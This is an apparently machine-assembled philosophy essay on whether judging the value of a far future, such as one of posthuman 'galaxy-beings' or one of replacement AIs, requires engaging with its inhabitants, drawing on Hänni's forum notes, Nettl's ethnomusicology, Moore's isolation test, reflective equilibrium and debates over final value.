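# Whether judging a distant future's value requires engaging with its inhabitants

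## The question and the concepts it uses

The value of the distant future is a subject in value theory, the branch of ethics concerned with which things are good and how good they are. Philosophers disagree about what judging such a future requires. Some rank whole possible worlds from a description. Others hold that people can judge the worth of a way of life only if they understand it, talk with the people who live it, or live it themselves. The disagreement matters most for futures a million years away, which would be stranger to people today than any foreign culture has been to a traveller.

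Suppose a viewer today watches videos from two possible futures. In one, alien AIs promptly replaced everything remotely human. In the other, human beings, singly or together, kept growing for a million years and became what Kaarel Hänni, in *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, calls galaxy-beings. The viewer can make little sense of either video and sees hardly anything in them that looks ethically meaningful. Does the viewer have any reason to prefer one world to the other? Hänni argues that there is a reason, and that a quick look at a video is a poor way to find it. The case is puzzling whatever one makes of that argument, because either world might be full of things worth having or empty of them, and the viewer needs some idea of what would settle the matter.

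*Evaluation in isolation* is judging a world from a description or recording, without contact with its inhabitants. The *inhabitants* are whoever lives in the future being judged, human or not. The opposite of evaluation in isolation is *engagement*, a word that covers several activities and appears in several quite different theses.

### Four claims

Someone who objects that a future "cannot be judged from outside" may have any of four claims in mind.

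The epistemic claim is that nobody can tell how good a future is without engaging with it. Bruno Nettl (2010), in *Music Education and Ethnomusicology*, recalls a similar view about music. If a European or American disliked a piece of Aboriginal didjeridu music, ethnomusicologists, who study the world's musics in their cultural settings, would say the dislike was irrelevant because the listener did not understand the musical language. If the listener liked the piece, they would say that was irrelevant too, because the reasons for liking it were probably wrong. The epistemic claim likewise discounts both favourable and hostile verdicts from people who have not engaged with the future they are judging.

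Engagement might be necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. In *Shadows in the Field*, a book on ethnomusicological fieldwork, Nettl recalls a teacher in Tehran telling him in 1969 that he would never understand Persian music, and that any uneducated Persian would understand it better by instinct. If the teacher was right, an outsider who studies for years gets closer to a sound judgement but never reaches one.

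The constitutive claim is that part of a thing's value depends on a relation to those who engage with it. For example, four generations of a family might have sung the same lullaby to their children, and an archive might keep a perfect recording of it. If some of the song's value lies in this family continuing to sing it, that value is absent when a stranger plays the recording, so the stranger has not overlooked it. The constitutive claim is about what value is, whereas the epistemic claim is about how to detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* separates the two questions in the same way.

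Some philosophers deny that a thing can be good for its own sake because of its relation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes a common argument for this view: if a thing is good only because of such a relation, then the relation is what is good for its own sake, and the thing is good only as a means to having it. The same entry calls the premise highly controversial, and many philosophers hold that a thing can be good for its own sake in virtue of how it stands to other things. The dispute makes little difference to the lullaby example, because the stranger's recording lacks the value whether that value belongs to the song or to the family's bond with it.

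The moral claim is that outsiders lack the standing to judge, however much they know. *The Song Is You* quotes an interviewer who raised a similar worry with the Indonesian musician Hardja Susilo, asking what right outsiders have to take up the gamelan, the percussion orchestra of Java and Bali. Susilo was honoured that they did, and replied that people don't lose their music when others take it: "if you take it then we have two". The interviewer was asking about playing, but the question of who may judge has the same form, and insiders can answer it by giving permission. That permission doesn't give outsiders knowledge, however, and Susilo's welcome doesn't make newcomers any better at hearing the music.

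The practical claim is that people have to choose using the tastes and evidence they have at the time. An eighteen-year-old school-leaver deciding between mathematics and composition cannot first live out both careers and compare them, and each career would probably shape her into someone who was glad to have chosen it. Even if an ideal observer could rank the two lives without error, she would still have to rely on her current tastes and evidence, because she has no access to the observer.

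These claims are logically independent, and conflating them causes much confusion. "Who are you to judge?" expresses the moral claim, but people often treat it as proof that an outsider cannot know the future's value. Someone could also accept the epistemic claim and reject the constitutive one, by holding that a future's value is settled independently of any observer but can be known only by those who have lived there.

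### Four grades of engagement

Suppose a concert pianist from Vienna hears recordings of songs by the Blackfoot, an Indigenous people of the North American Plains. According to Nettl's *Second Thoughts*, most of the songs share one form and the same melodic contours, with a small number of drum rhythms and a uniform singing style. He writes that they sound passionate but, as sound, are not terribly interesting to outsiders, or even to the Blackfoot, who do not regard music as a thing of beauty to analyse. If the pianist judges the music now, she has evaluated it in isolation. She could go further in four ways.

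The pianist could *retrace the reasons* behind the songs without singing a note. In Blackfoot thinking, songs come from visions in which a supernatural being sings a song once to the visionary. A song is an object that its owner can give away or perhaps sell, and, like a ceremonial rattle, it can't be altered. One Blackfoot teacher told Nettl that the right way to do anything is to sing the right song with it. Knowing this, the pianist can see that she was marking the songs down for lacking a variety that nobody had been trying to achieve.

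History also belongs under this heading. Nettl has come to suspect that the songs collectors recorded in the twentieth century are remnants of a more complex music, most of it lost when European diseases killed a huge part of the Native population. As a student he learned that the Native population north of Mexico had never exceeded one or two million, but he now thinks about twenty million is a more reasonable estimate. He admits that nobody knows what the older music sounded like, but it matters to the pianist whether the plainness she hears was a choice or the result of a catastrophe.

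She could *learn the practice*, in this case by learning to sing. Nettl's teachers would have found that strange for a scholar. In the 1950s Mantle Hood and others began to teach Asian musics through performance, and ethnomusicologists now consider learning to perform central to fieldwork. Practice teaches distinctions that an explanation may not. Nettl recalls in *Shadows in the Field* that two songs he had heard as identical were different, while two that had sounded very different to him were the same.

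She could *exchange arguments* with the singers. If she tells them that their songs are simple, they may partly agree, since by Nettl's account Blackfoot people regard Western music as complicated and hard to learn. But they also believe that music matters less to white people than to them. She has to answer this criticism of her tradition or concede the point, at least in part. The singers can't respond to her remarks through a book or recording.

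Or she could *develop together with them*, staying for decades and making new music with people who also listen to hers. Ethnomusicologists around 1950 would have called the result spoiled. Nettl shared their preference for "authentic" music until he moved to Detroit and met immigrant communities. These communities had kept some songs that their old countries had abandoned, and were changing others through city life and contact with their neighbours. After thirty years, the pianist would be judging songs she had helped make, and the singers would have influenced how she judged them. If she only read or practised, she would have to change, but the tradition could stay as it was.

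In *The Politics of Recognition*, Charles Taylor describes how learning to judge unfamiliar music changes a listener's standards. He writes that someone who approaches an Indian raga with the ideas of value implicit in Bach's keyboard music will "forever" miss the point. The listener has to develop new vocabularies of comparison that let her see her old assumptions as one possibility beside another. Taylor calls this a "fusion of horizons", a term from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. A listener who comes to admire the raga does so partly because her standards have changed, so she could not have stated in advance what would count as success.

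A higher grade of engagement does not always include the lower ones. A neighbour may sing along for years without asking where the songs came from, and a historian may know all the reasons behind them but have no ear for music. The grades also require different conditions. Good archives would let someone retrace the reasons, and learn a fair amount of the practice, after the last singer had died. Argument and joint development need living partners within reach, so neither is possible with the inhabitants of a future a million years away. The claim that engagement is necessary is therefore hard to assess until its defender says which activity is meant.

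### Good for someone, and good

In *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka (2014) separates the theory of value, which is about states of affairs, from the theory of the right, which is about actions. For example, pleasure can be good, and keeping a promise can be right. Whether the galaxy-beings' world is good is a question about value, while whether anyone ought to aim for it is a question about action. Only consequentialists, who hold that one ought to do whatever would be best, can answer the second question directly from a ranking of worlds.

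An *axiology* is a theory that ranks possible worlds as better or worse. A hedonistic axiology, for instance, might rank worlds by their total pleasure minus their total pain. Someone who accepts it needs to know how much pleasure and pain each video's world contains, but needs to interpret the inhabitants' projects only as clues to what they feel.

Axiologies differ deeply over which kinds of value they count. A conversation can be *good for* a lonely man, meaning that it benefits him. Philosophers also speak of *impersonal value*, which things have when they are good simply, without being good for anyone in particular. A machine that plays exquisite music in an empty universe benefits nobody, but if its playing makes that universe better than a silent one, the playing has impersonal value.

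The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of relating what is good for someone to what is good simply. On a point-of-view theory, what is good for Jack is good from Jack's point of view, and what is good simply is good from the point of view of the universe. Defenders of this theory have to explain what a point of view is, if both Jack and the universe can have one. On an agglomerative theory, what is good simply is the sum of what is good for everyone. Its defenders have to say whose good counts, because people also say that sunbathing in a certain outfit is not good for one's tan line, and defenders don't want to include the welfare of tan lines in the sum.

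Other philosophers accept only one of the two concepts. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard each hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. G. E. Moore, by contrast, struggled to make sense of "good for" at all. Most arguments on either side try to show that one of the concepts is incoherent or superfluous. Aaron Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, judges that none of these has proved decisive and suggests working instead from considered judgements about which things have value. If Kraut and Korsgaard are right, the viewer of the two videos must first find out whether anyone in these worlds can be benefited. If impersonal value exists, a world might have worth even if she finds no such being in it.

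### Realism, subjectivism and reflective equilibrium

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. *Subjectivism* ties value to the attitudes of some person or group. Taylor illustrates the difference by asking whether a culture can demand, as a right, that others find its works great. He argues that if a judgement of worth registers something independent of our wills, demanding it makes no more sense than demanding that people find the earth round or flat. If it does not, praising the works is only taking sides, which is not the respect the culture wanted.

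Taylor has little sympathy for subjectivism, and he criticizes a simple form of it, in which a verdict merely expresses liking or dislike. More careful versions tie value to what a person would care about after much better thinking, so people can be wrong about their own values. A realist may treat engagement as a way to detect value that already exists, while a subjectivist may think it informs or changes the attitudes on which value depends.

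Neither definition includes a method for resolving clashes between judgements. Moral philosophers usually adjust particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other, a state John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman had already described the same mutual adjustment for rules of inference, where people give up a rule if it permits inferences they will not accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not drop. Rawls starts from considered judgements, which are those a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain from the answer.

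1. A woman is confident that a world of contented beings who never learn or make anything would be a poor one. She also thinks that a world of silent creatures absorbed in mathematics would be worthless.
2. She considers the principle that a world is better the more contentment it contains. It ranks the idle world very high, so it conflicts with her first judgement, and she changes the principle to count understanding as well.
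3. The new principle gives the silent mathematicians some value. She looks again at her low opinion of them, decides that it came from their being dull company, and drops it. Judgements and principle now agree.

She has reached what Rawls calls a narrow equilibrium, close to where she began. The Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls follows Goodman this far but also requires her to consider rival theories and the philosophical arguments for and against them. The result is wide equilibrium, and reaching it can overturn a person's outlook. Rawls allowed that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. He called the method "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no objective moral truths, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also cites realists, such as David Brink, who think it can provide evidence of such truths.

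A philosopher can carry out all of the standard form of the procedure alone. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit instead discussed their theory of social disadvantage with disadvantaged people and those who provide services for them, and revised it in response to their interviewees' intuitions and theories.

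## Why recordings of a distant world may not show its value

Hänni wrote *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* after a discussion about what kind of future people should steer toward. By late April 2026, he had posted it in a thread of informal notes on the online forum LessWrong. Readers replied to some of the other notes in the thread, but not to this one.

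Hänni grants that the viewer of the two videos would probably recognise a little in the galaxy-beings' world. People already do research, teach and form friendships, and some of these projects could continue for a million years in forms that are not too hard to notice. But much of what is valuable there would still look strange to her.

### First reactions and considered preferences

He argues against trusting a quick look at a recording, on the premise that a first reaction is not a considered preference. He writes that the viewer lacks "immediate access" to her true preferences about such a world. He also suspects that rating whole "spacetime blocks" from outside makes people forget how much they care about things.

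Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium already filter judgements in a similar way. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* excludes any judgement that rests on an empirical error. If the viewer calls the beings idle when they are composing, this rule removes her verdict. A more careful viewer's verdict would survive, because she believes almost nothing about the beings and therefore nothing false. The "confidence constraint", which admits only judgements held with little or no doubt, might exclude her verdict instead. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Raz for the view that doubtful judgements will probably not survive reflection, and that this is no reason to dismiss them beforehand. If so, the viewer should keep her sense of emptiness as weak evidence while she finds out more.

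*Human Values ≠ Goodness* gives first reactions a larger role. It advises people to look for their values by noticing which things feel "really yummy" to imagine and make them yearn. A viewer of the recordings can apply this test only to what she can imagine, which so far is just how the galaxy-beings' world looks. If she feels no yearning, she can't yet conclude that the world holds little she values, just as someone who has watched silent footage of a seminar in a foreign language can't yet tell whether she would long to join the conversation.

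In forum comments under the name Kaarel, Hänni denies that people have a secret set of values, fixed before they think, which they could access directly by looking inside. He holds that values come out of thinking, including thinking with other people. His phrase "true preferences" seems to conflict with this, because it suggests that the viewer already has these preferences and only needs to discover them. He may mean the preferences she would be right to form after enough thought. But if thinking partly creates a person's values, different courses of thought may create different values, and she may have no single set of true preferences.

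### Retracing the decisions

The next premise is that a thoughtfully developed world rests on very many decisions whose reasons aren't visible. Suppose a viewer from 1600 watches a silent film of modern surgeons preparing to operate. They scrub their hands for several minutes, hold them in the air and avoid touching the door. This looks like a ritual to her, because the reason for it is germs, which she can't see in the film and has no concept of. After a million years, a world would contain a great many practices like this, and most would depend on earlier ones.

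Hänni infers that judging such a world may mean thinking through its decisions in the order the inhabitants made them. The viewer would learn the context of each decision, hear the arguments, become clever enough to follow them, and perhaps try relevant experiences. This would mostly involve retracing the inhabitants' reasons, but also learning some practices. Hänni allows that other kinds of thinking might also work.

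In *alignment is infinite*, Hänni gives a reason why the practices are hard to leave out. He argues that people often can't understand a new way of thinking adequately until someone is using it, because understanding it takes some playing around. He finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 picking out the internet as something to understand and manage. He also can't imagine anyone before Euclid understanding the axiomatic method, in which mathematicians derive theorems from stated assumptions, without developing it. Gödel and others discovered important things about the method only two millennia later. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a note on how neural networks learn that he wrote as kh, he says that a thinker needs some "sensible path" to any concept.

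These examples are good evidence that the viewer must learn a lot before she judges, but they don't show that she must learn it in historical order. Students learn calculus in a year from textbooks that omit most of the disputes of the seventeenth century. The viewer could learn the galaxy-beings' mathematics the same way if they had written textbooks. The order matters more when she asks whether the beings decided well, because textbooks seldom describe the options that were rejected.

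Retracing has its own danger, because the viewer might accept the inhabitants' arguments one at a time and end up approving of a world she should have rejected. A woman who joins a sect may likewise find every step reasonable: a dinner, a weekend course, a loan, a break with her sister. Good judgement at each step reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If a world rests on a thousand decisions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Hänni agrees that not every path of reasonable-seeming steps is fine. He also assumes that the world in the video developed thoughtfully, but the viewer cannot confirm this by watching it.

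### A million years alone

Suppose the viewer now does all her thinking alone. Hänni expects that after a million years, if she has hardly tried to do anything together with the beings in the video, she will probably still find their world poor compared to what it could have been. He adds in a footnote that this is probably true even if she comes to understand their world quite well. This need not be the galaxy-beings' fault. He guesses that other paths her own solitary thinking could have taken would also seem silly to her, and that if she started again from today a dozen times, always alone, the twelve resulting thinkers would look down on one another.

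He compares them to the adults whom one child might become. The child could grow up to be a mathematician, a philosopher, an engineer or a composer, and in each case think that the other paths would have been much worse. A girl of eight who likes puzzles and the piano might become a mathematician who thinks, at fifty, that a life of writing quartets would have wasted her mind, or a composer who thinks the same about writing proofs. Either woman may have reasoned well and know what the other job involves. But like the school-leaver facing the same two careers, she would judge the life she didn't lead by standards that her own choice gave her.

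The analogy makes it plausible that people could disagree without either being mistaken, but Hänni needs a stronger disagreement. Real mathematicians go to concerts, and one who is sure that composing would have been a bad life for her can still think that composers do something worthwhile. She is judging what would have been good for her, whereas the solitary thinker is judging whether a whole world is any good. Mathematicians and composers also share schools, meals and a language, contact that the solitary thinker lacks. Hänni guesses that a million years of separation might turn "worse for me" into "empty", but he gives no evidence beyond the analogy.

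The last premise is that the inhabitants think highly of their world. One of them might be a version of the viewer who helped develop that world throughout its history. Other people would have influenced her growth, and she might have merged with them entirely, but Hänni thinks this is probably as it should be, because people already form their values together to a large extent. Today's viewer therefore has two possible later versions, each with a million years of thought behind her, who disagree about whether the same world is splendid or poor.

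Hänni thinks the outsider need not defer to the insider and may reasonably conclude that the world has "gone off the rails". He also rejects relativism, so he can't resolve their disagreement by calling the world good for one woman and bad for the other.

### How much a solitary verdict counts

Two of these premises seem to conflict. Hänni recommends retracing a world's decisions as a way to judge it properly, but also predicts that a solitary thinker who understands the world will still find it poor. Either the thinker's low opinion should stand, or understanding a world is not enough to judge it properly.

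Part of the conflict disappears if retracing means more than understanding. A viewer who went through all the inhabitants' decisions, trying their experiences along the way, would in effect be growing up in their world a million years later. She might come to care about what they care about. A thinker who developed alone and studied the world afterwards might understand every decision without caring about any of them. Hänni's footnote clearly covers the thinker but may not cover the viewer. But the more retracing resembles an upbringing, the more reason there is to wonder whether the viewer would have come to approve of any world she retraced.

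The solitary thinker's verdict has a similar weakness. Suppose that half the worlds she might study are good and half are worthless. She rejects 95% of the good ones, because she did not grow up in them, and 99% of the worthless ones. Her rejection raises the probability that a world is worthless from 50% to only 99/(99 + 95), or about 51%. Her approval raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. These numbers are invented, but a rejection from anyone who would reject nearly every world provides little information. If Hänni is right about solitary thinkers, people should discount their rejections and take their rare approval seriously.

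### Three readings of the disagreement

If neither woman has to defer, there may or may not be a fact about which of them is right.

Perhaps the question has an answer, and at least one of the two thinkers is missing evidence. This is closest to what Hänni writes in an exchange about the expected value of actions, where he compares such judgements to arithmetic: someone who calculates 2 + 2 is working out a sum, not what she would conclude if she tried to work it out. He adds that moral antirealism is false in an important sense. If the comparison holds, two thinkers can reach opposite conclusions after a million years even though the question has an answer, just as a mathematical statement can be true without being provable.

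The missing evidence might concern a whole kind of value. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg suggests that value may have emerged in steps. Complex life may have had some value, conscious life more, and beings who think about justice more still. He sees no reason why this should stop with humans, and compares people today to a primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value there is. The solitary thinker might lack the kind of mind that the next step requires, and the inhabitants might lack something that she has. Either way, a defender of this reading has to explain how someone could think carefully for a million years and still miss this kind of value.

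The two women might also both be right, because there are many goods and this world has only some of them. The solitary thinker finds the world poor compared to what it could have been, while the inhabitants find a great deal in it that is worth doing. Similarly, a composer living in a city with excellent laboratories and no music can miss the music and still admire the research. This reading fits the child analogy well but fits Hänni's word "silly" less well, since people who call an activity silly usually mean that it is no good at all. Its defenders also need some limit on what counts as a good, because otherwise every world would be rich in something.

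The remaining possibility is that value is relative to a perspective. The world would then be good from the inhabitants' developed outlook and poor from the solitary thinker's, with nothing further to find out. Hänni rejects relativism, yet he predicts that one person's separate solitary reflections would end in mutual contempt, which is what a relativist would expect. But relativism is a problem for his opening premise. If today's viewer could develop into a dozen thinkers who disagree, she has no single true preference about the video that she could get wrong in her first reaction. He could still call that reaction hasty if all twelve would reject it.

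Contact between the two women would give some evidence about which reading is correct. If the outsider had missed something, an inhabitant might show it to her, and afterwards she could say what it was. If each had been attending to different goods, each might come to appreciate the other's without giving up her own. If value were relative, the outsider would change her verdict only if her standards changed, and an inhabitant who moved in with the outsider would gradually take on the outsider's standards. The test is imperfect, because learning to see a real value can also change a person's standards, as Taylor's example of the raga suggests.

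### Two worlds with the same video

A year of footage might show beings standing around a lit grid and sliding small tokens across it. Sometimes they all stop. Now and then they sweep away an arrangement that took them weeks to make.

The two videos match frame for frame by coincidence. In one world, the beings are mathematicians, and each arrangement of tokens is an attempted proof. They stop when someone finds a gap and clear the grid when they give up on a conjecture. In the other world, the beings copied the motions from their parents, who had copied them from theirs, and the tokens stand for nothing. Nobody there is curious about the grid, enjoys the sliding or would mind if it ended.

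The mathematicians' world and the copyists' world produce the same recording. If the mathematicians' world is more valuable, no rule for judging value from recordings alone can be right about both. Greater intelligence would not help a viewer who had only the video. But a written description that included what the tokens mean, and what the beings would do if something went wrong, would let her tell the two worlds apart without meeting anyone.

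A visitor might secretly move one token. The mathematicians would notice that a step no longer follows, argue about it and repair the proof. The copyists would carry on, or put the token back because that was where it had always been. The visitor would also find abandoned proofs and quarrels over them in the mathematicians' archives, but not in the copyists'.

The solitary thinker who finds the mathematicians silly could do the same checks and get the same results. Retracing would teach her that the mathematicians have reasons for what they do, even if she never comes to care about those reasons. Hänni can recommend retracing and predict her low opinion without contradiction, as long as he doesn't expect retracing alone to settle how good the world is.

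Evidence that the beings reason carefully wouldn't settle whether their activity has value, because people can reason carefully about something worthless. In a third world with the same footage, the tokens might form an astrological chart, and the beings might argue skillfully about planetary influences that do not exist, filling their archives with objections and replies. A lack of reasons wouldn't prove an activity worthless either. If the copyists loved sliding tokens, a hedonist would count their pleasure, whether or not the tokens meant anything.

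A viewer today can't visit a distant world or open its archives. In Hänni's view, she should instead consider how each world came about, and expect more value from one that humans grew into than from one that replaced them.

### Whether suffering is easier to see

Some things about a world may seem obvious without engaging with its inhabitants. If the video showed millions of people burning alive, it would seem absurd to retrace the inhabitants' decisions before condemning their world. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* includes an offer to bet $2,000 against $1 that a reader, if waterboarded, would want to stop within three minutes. The bet makes sense only for someone more than about 99.95% sure of winning, yet it is open to readers whose projects and culture the bettor knows nothing about. Antti Kauppinen and Jaakko Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give the badness of torment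 as an example of a conviction that people already hold when they begin ethical inquiry and should take seriously unless they have a specific reason to doubt it.

The bet is safe because the bettor knows how human bodies respond to near-drowning. A viewer of the galaxy-beings doesn't know how their bodies respond to anything, so he can't tell whether a writhing one is playing or a still one is in agony. Even among humans, silent film of someone laughing hard can look like sobbing, and a runner who grimaces near the finish may not want to stop. Two worlds might produce the same video of flickering lattices even if one contained beings in torment and the other contained nobody.

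The viewer therefore cannot condemn what she sees until she finds out whether the lattices contain anyone who feels, which of these beings' states are unpleasant, and whether the beings try to end those states. This is already a modest kind of retracing, because she is asking what role a state plays in a life.

Judging agony takes far less than a million years of shared development, however. Once she has good grounds to believe that a state is agony, she can count it against the inhabitants' world without learning their arts or joining their projects. It was hard both to discover what the mathematicians were doing and to decide whether it was worth doing, but with agony only the discovery is hard. More kinds of mind may also feel pain than enjoy proofs. Sandberg thinks that fish in the Silurian oceans might already have felt it, hundreds of millions of years before anyone thought about justice.

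Hänni's argument is compatible with this, because he was answering a viewer who saw nothing worth having in the video. A viewer who correctly identifies torment has found something bad, and it stays bad however profound the inhabitants' projects are. But she could still misjudge how much it counts. A mountaineer who loses two toes to frostbite suffers, but she may still think the climb was worth it. An outsider who knows only about the toes can't tell whether she is right.

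## Judging a world from outside

The outsider who knows only about the mountaineer's toes lacks facts that somebody could tell her, such as how the climb went, what the mountaineer had hoped for, and whether she would go again. The outsider could learn these facts without climbing anything herself. A defender of evaluation in isolation can generalise from this and argue that outsiders misjudge a world because their description of it leaves too much out, and that a fuller one would correct them.

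1. How good a world is depends only on what that world is like.
2. A full enough description tells a reader what the world is like.
3. A reader who understands the description therefore knows everything on which the world's value depends.

Someone judging a world from a description might meet its inhabitants to understand the description better or check that it is true, but the meeting would add nothing else that bears on the world's value. It might make the judgement worse, since people find it awkward to condemn their hosts. Philosophers who rank populations by their members' welfare levels work from descriptions, without meeting anyone.

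### Moore's isolation test

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore famously defended the first step. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks which things people would still judge good if those things existed in absolute isolation. A universe containing nothing but banknotes would be worthless, for example, which shows that money is good only as a means. In a passage from his later book *Ethics*, quoted in the blog post *British Ethical Theorists 0015* (2019), Moore calls a thing intrinsically good if its existence would be good "even if it existed quite alone". The blogger thinks that all value depends on desires, and so denies that anything has value in isolation, but still sees some use for the test. Someone with that view might use it to find out what she wants for its own sake.

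Moore's best-known use of the method is in the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, "Hedonism", where he argues against Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had argued that nothing seems good on reflection "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate, even though people call landscapes beautiful. In his view, people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds. He accepted that an artist may work without thinking of an audience, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who possesses it. But he expected most people to agree, once they saw the alternatives clearly, that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they lead to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

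Moore asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then a world that is one heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the one or hate the other. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that anyone who could produce it, and could do nothing better, would have a duty to do so. If he is right even in this extreme case, Sidgwick's principle is false, and beauty adds value to every world that contains it, whether or not anyone there admires it.

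Moore's example is weak because he removes the spectators from both worlds but can't remove the reader, who enjoys picturing the sunset and recoils from picturing the filth. Moore builds the ugly world out of whatever is most disgusting "to us", and a creature with different tastes might rank the two worlds the other way round. He could reply that people often discount how a thing feels to imagine, as when they judge an operation worth having although they can't bear to picture it. But they have other grounds for approving of the operation, such as the patient's recovery. It is hard to say what grounds the reader has for valuing a beauty that nobody sees, once she has discounted her own enjoyment in imagining it.

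Moore and Sidgwick disagree less about real cases than the example suggests. Later in the book, Moore concedes that the mere existence of beauty has negligible value compared with someone's consciousness of it. If either philosopher were shown a recording of a distant future, he would first want to know whether it contained any minds.

Sidgwick's restriction to *human* excellence matters more for such a future. He set aside the perfecting of animals because no one seemed to propose it as an end in itself, and other "extra-human intelligences" because no one could yet discuss scientifically how human actions affect them. These were reasons to leave nonhuman excellence out of a nineteenth-century treatise, but they don't show it is worthless. A philosopher could keep Sidgwick's link between value and consciousness, drop the restriction, and count whatever excellence the galaxy-beings achieve.

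### Wholes and their parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the book's opening chapter, Moore considers why beauty is worth so much more when someone sees it. He argues that consciousness cannot simply add its own value, because people are conscious of dull things all day and little good comes of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unseen waterfall is worth 1, bare awareness is worth 1, and somebody's awareness of the waterfall is worth 50. The extra 48 belongs only to the whole that the waterfall and the awareness make up.

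Moore calls a whole an *organic unity* when its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He insists that each part is worth exactly what it would be worth alone. Crediting the waterfall with the value of the whole it belongs to would be as wrong as concluding that each stone in a pair is two.

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the principle that a whole's value can differ from the sum of its parts' values by asking how the value of a life relates to the value of its days. The simplest theory adds up the value of the days. But many people would prefer a life that climbs from misery to delight over one that sinks from delight to misery, even if the totals were the same. Someone who thinks values always add up can reply that the later days of the improving life contain relief and pride, so the totals are not equal. Examples like this are hard to settle because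 it is difficult to hold every part constant. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle.

If Moore is right, a judge must choose carefully what to isolate. A single bar of a fugue may be worth nothing alone, and a judge who isolates the moment when the mathematicians sweep their tokens off the grid will find nothing worth having in it. Any value belongs to the whole inquiry, which might last for centuries. The judge should therefore isolate the largest whole that could change her answer.

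She must also have that whole in mind. Moore holds that people cannot compare the values of things they do not have in mind. He admits that the best possible state of things might consist entirely of goods no one has yet imagined, and says nobody is entitled to assert or deny this. By this standard, a viewer who watches a video of the galaxy-beings and finds their world empty has not yet carried out the isolation test, because she has the video in mind rather than their world.

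### Whose point of view?

Many people are drawn to the outside standpoint because they distrust their own. Sidgwick wrote that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. A doctor with one dose of a drug may want to give it to her brother, but from this point of view his being her brother gives him no priority over a stranger who needs it more. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that a view is more objective the less it relies on the judge's position and make-up, including the kind of creature she is. A viewer who dislikes the galaxy-beings because they have no faces can notice that a fondness for faces is a human trait, and stop counting the lack of faces against them.

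This kind of impartiality differs from Moore's isolation. Moore imagines a *thing* without its surroundings, while Sidgwick and Nagel ask the *judge* to set aside her attachments. Sidgwick adopted the impartial standpoint and still denied that unseen beauty has value. An impartial judge can also consider a thing's surroundings, as she does when deciding whether a payment was a gift or a bribe.

A judge can engage with the people she is judging and still be impartial. A magistrate, for example, tries to be impartial by hearing both sides. People often discover their own parochial assumptions only when a foreigner doesn't share them, and someone who reads a description alone has nobody to correct her when she misreads it. The hope of escaping bias is therefore a good reason to seek an impartial standpoint, but a poor reason to prefer judging a world in isolation to exchanging arguments with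 its inhabitants.

### Things valued for their history

The main objection to isolation is that it can remove part of what the judge is supposed to be judging. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one: whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means to something else, and whether the thing has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere. Philosophers call the value a thing has for its own sake its *final value*. Moore held that final value must be intrinsic, so that it depends only on what the thing is like in itself, but Korsgaard disagrees.

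One of her examples is a mink coat. People who want one won't exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka is warmer, so they value the coat as more than a way to keep warm. But its value depends on how human bodies respond to cold, on the economy, and on what mink symbolises. The coat would be pointless if it existed quite alone, so it would be absurd to call it good in itself.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that philosophers should at least leave open the possibility that a thing's value as an end depends partly on its relations. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Although the pen is no longer needed for signing, Kagan suggests that the world is richer for its continued existence. An identical pen from the same workshop would lack this value, and nobody could discover the difference by considering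 either pen in isolation. Matthes, in *Engaging with the Past*, mentions the Parthenon, the redwood forests and the tea ceremony, which people often value simply for their history. Langton (2007) argues that value can come from outside a thing and still be objective.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that the famous examples fail by their own defenders' standards. According to Kagan, the pen has final value because it was useful. But it was useful only because the good it helped bring about was valuable. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of something else, which a common account of final value rules out. Tucker thinks the pen has *sentimental value* instead, because it moves people who care about Lincoln. Sentimental value can be important, but it is value for those people and doesn't count from the perspective of the universe.

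The reply is ingenious but not conclusive. A man may want to repair an old lighthouse because of the sailors it saved, even though no ship will pass it again. The sailors explain why the lighthouse deserves his care, but he isn't repairing it for their sake. If he is being reasonable, people can have good reason to care about a thing for its own sake even when that reason involves the value of something else. Tucker also admits that the argument may not cover some examples, such as a forest valued for being untouched by humans, whose value doesn't obviously come from any other valuable thing.

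A follower of Moore could answer instead that the pen alone may be worth nothing, but that the pen and the signing together might form a valuable organic unity. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000) think this reverses the explanation, because any value in the larger state comes from the pen. They add that fitting responses to value include admiring, respecting, protecting or cherishing a thing, as well as preferring or promoting a state. If so, a ranking of worlds leaves out some of what people owe to the valuable things in them.

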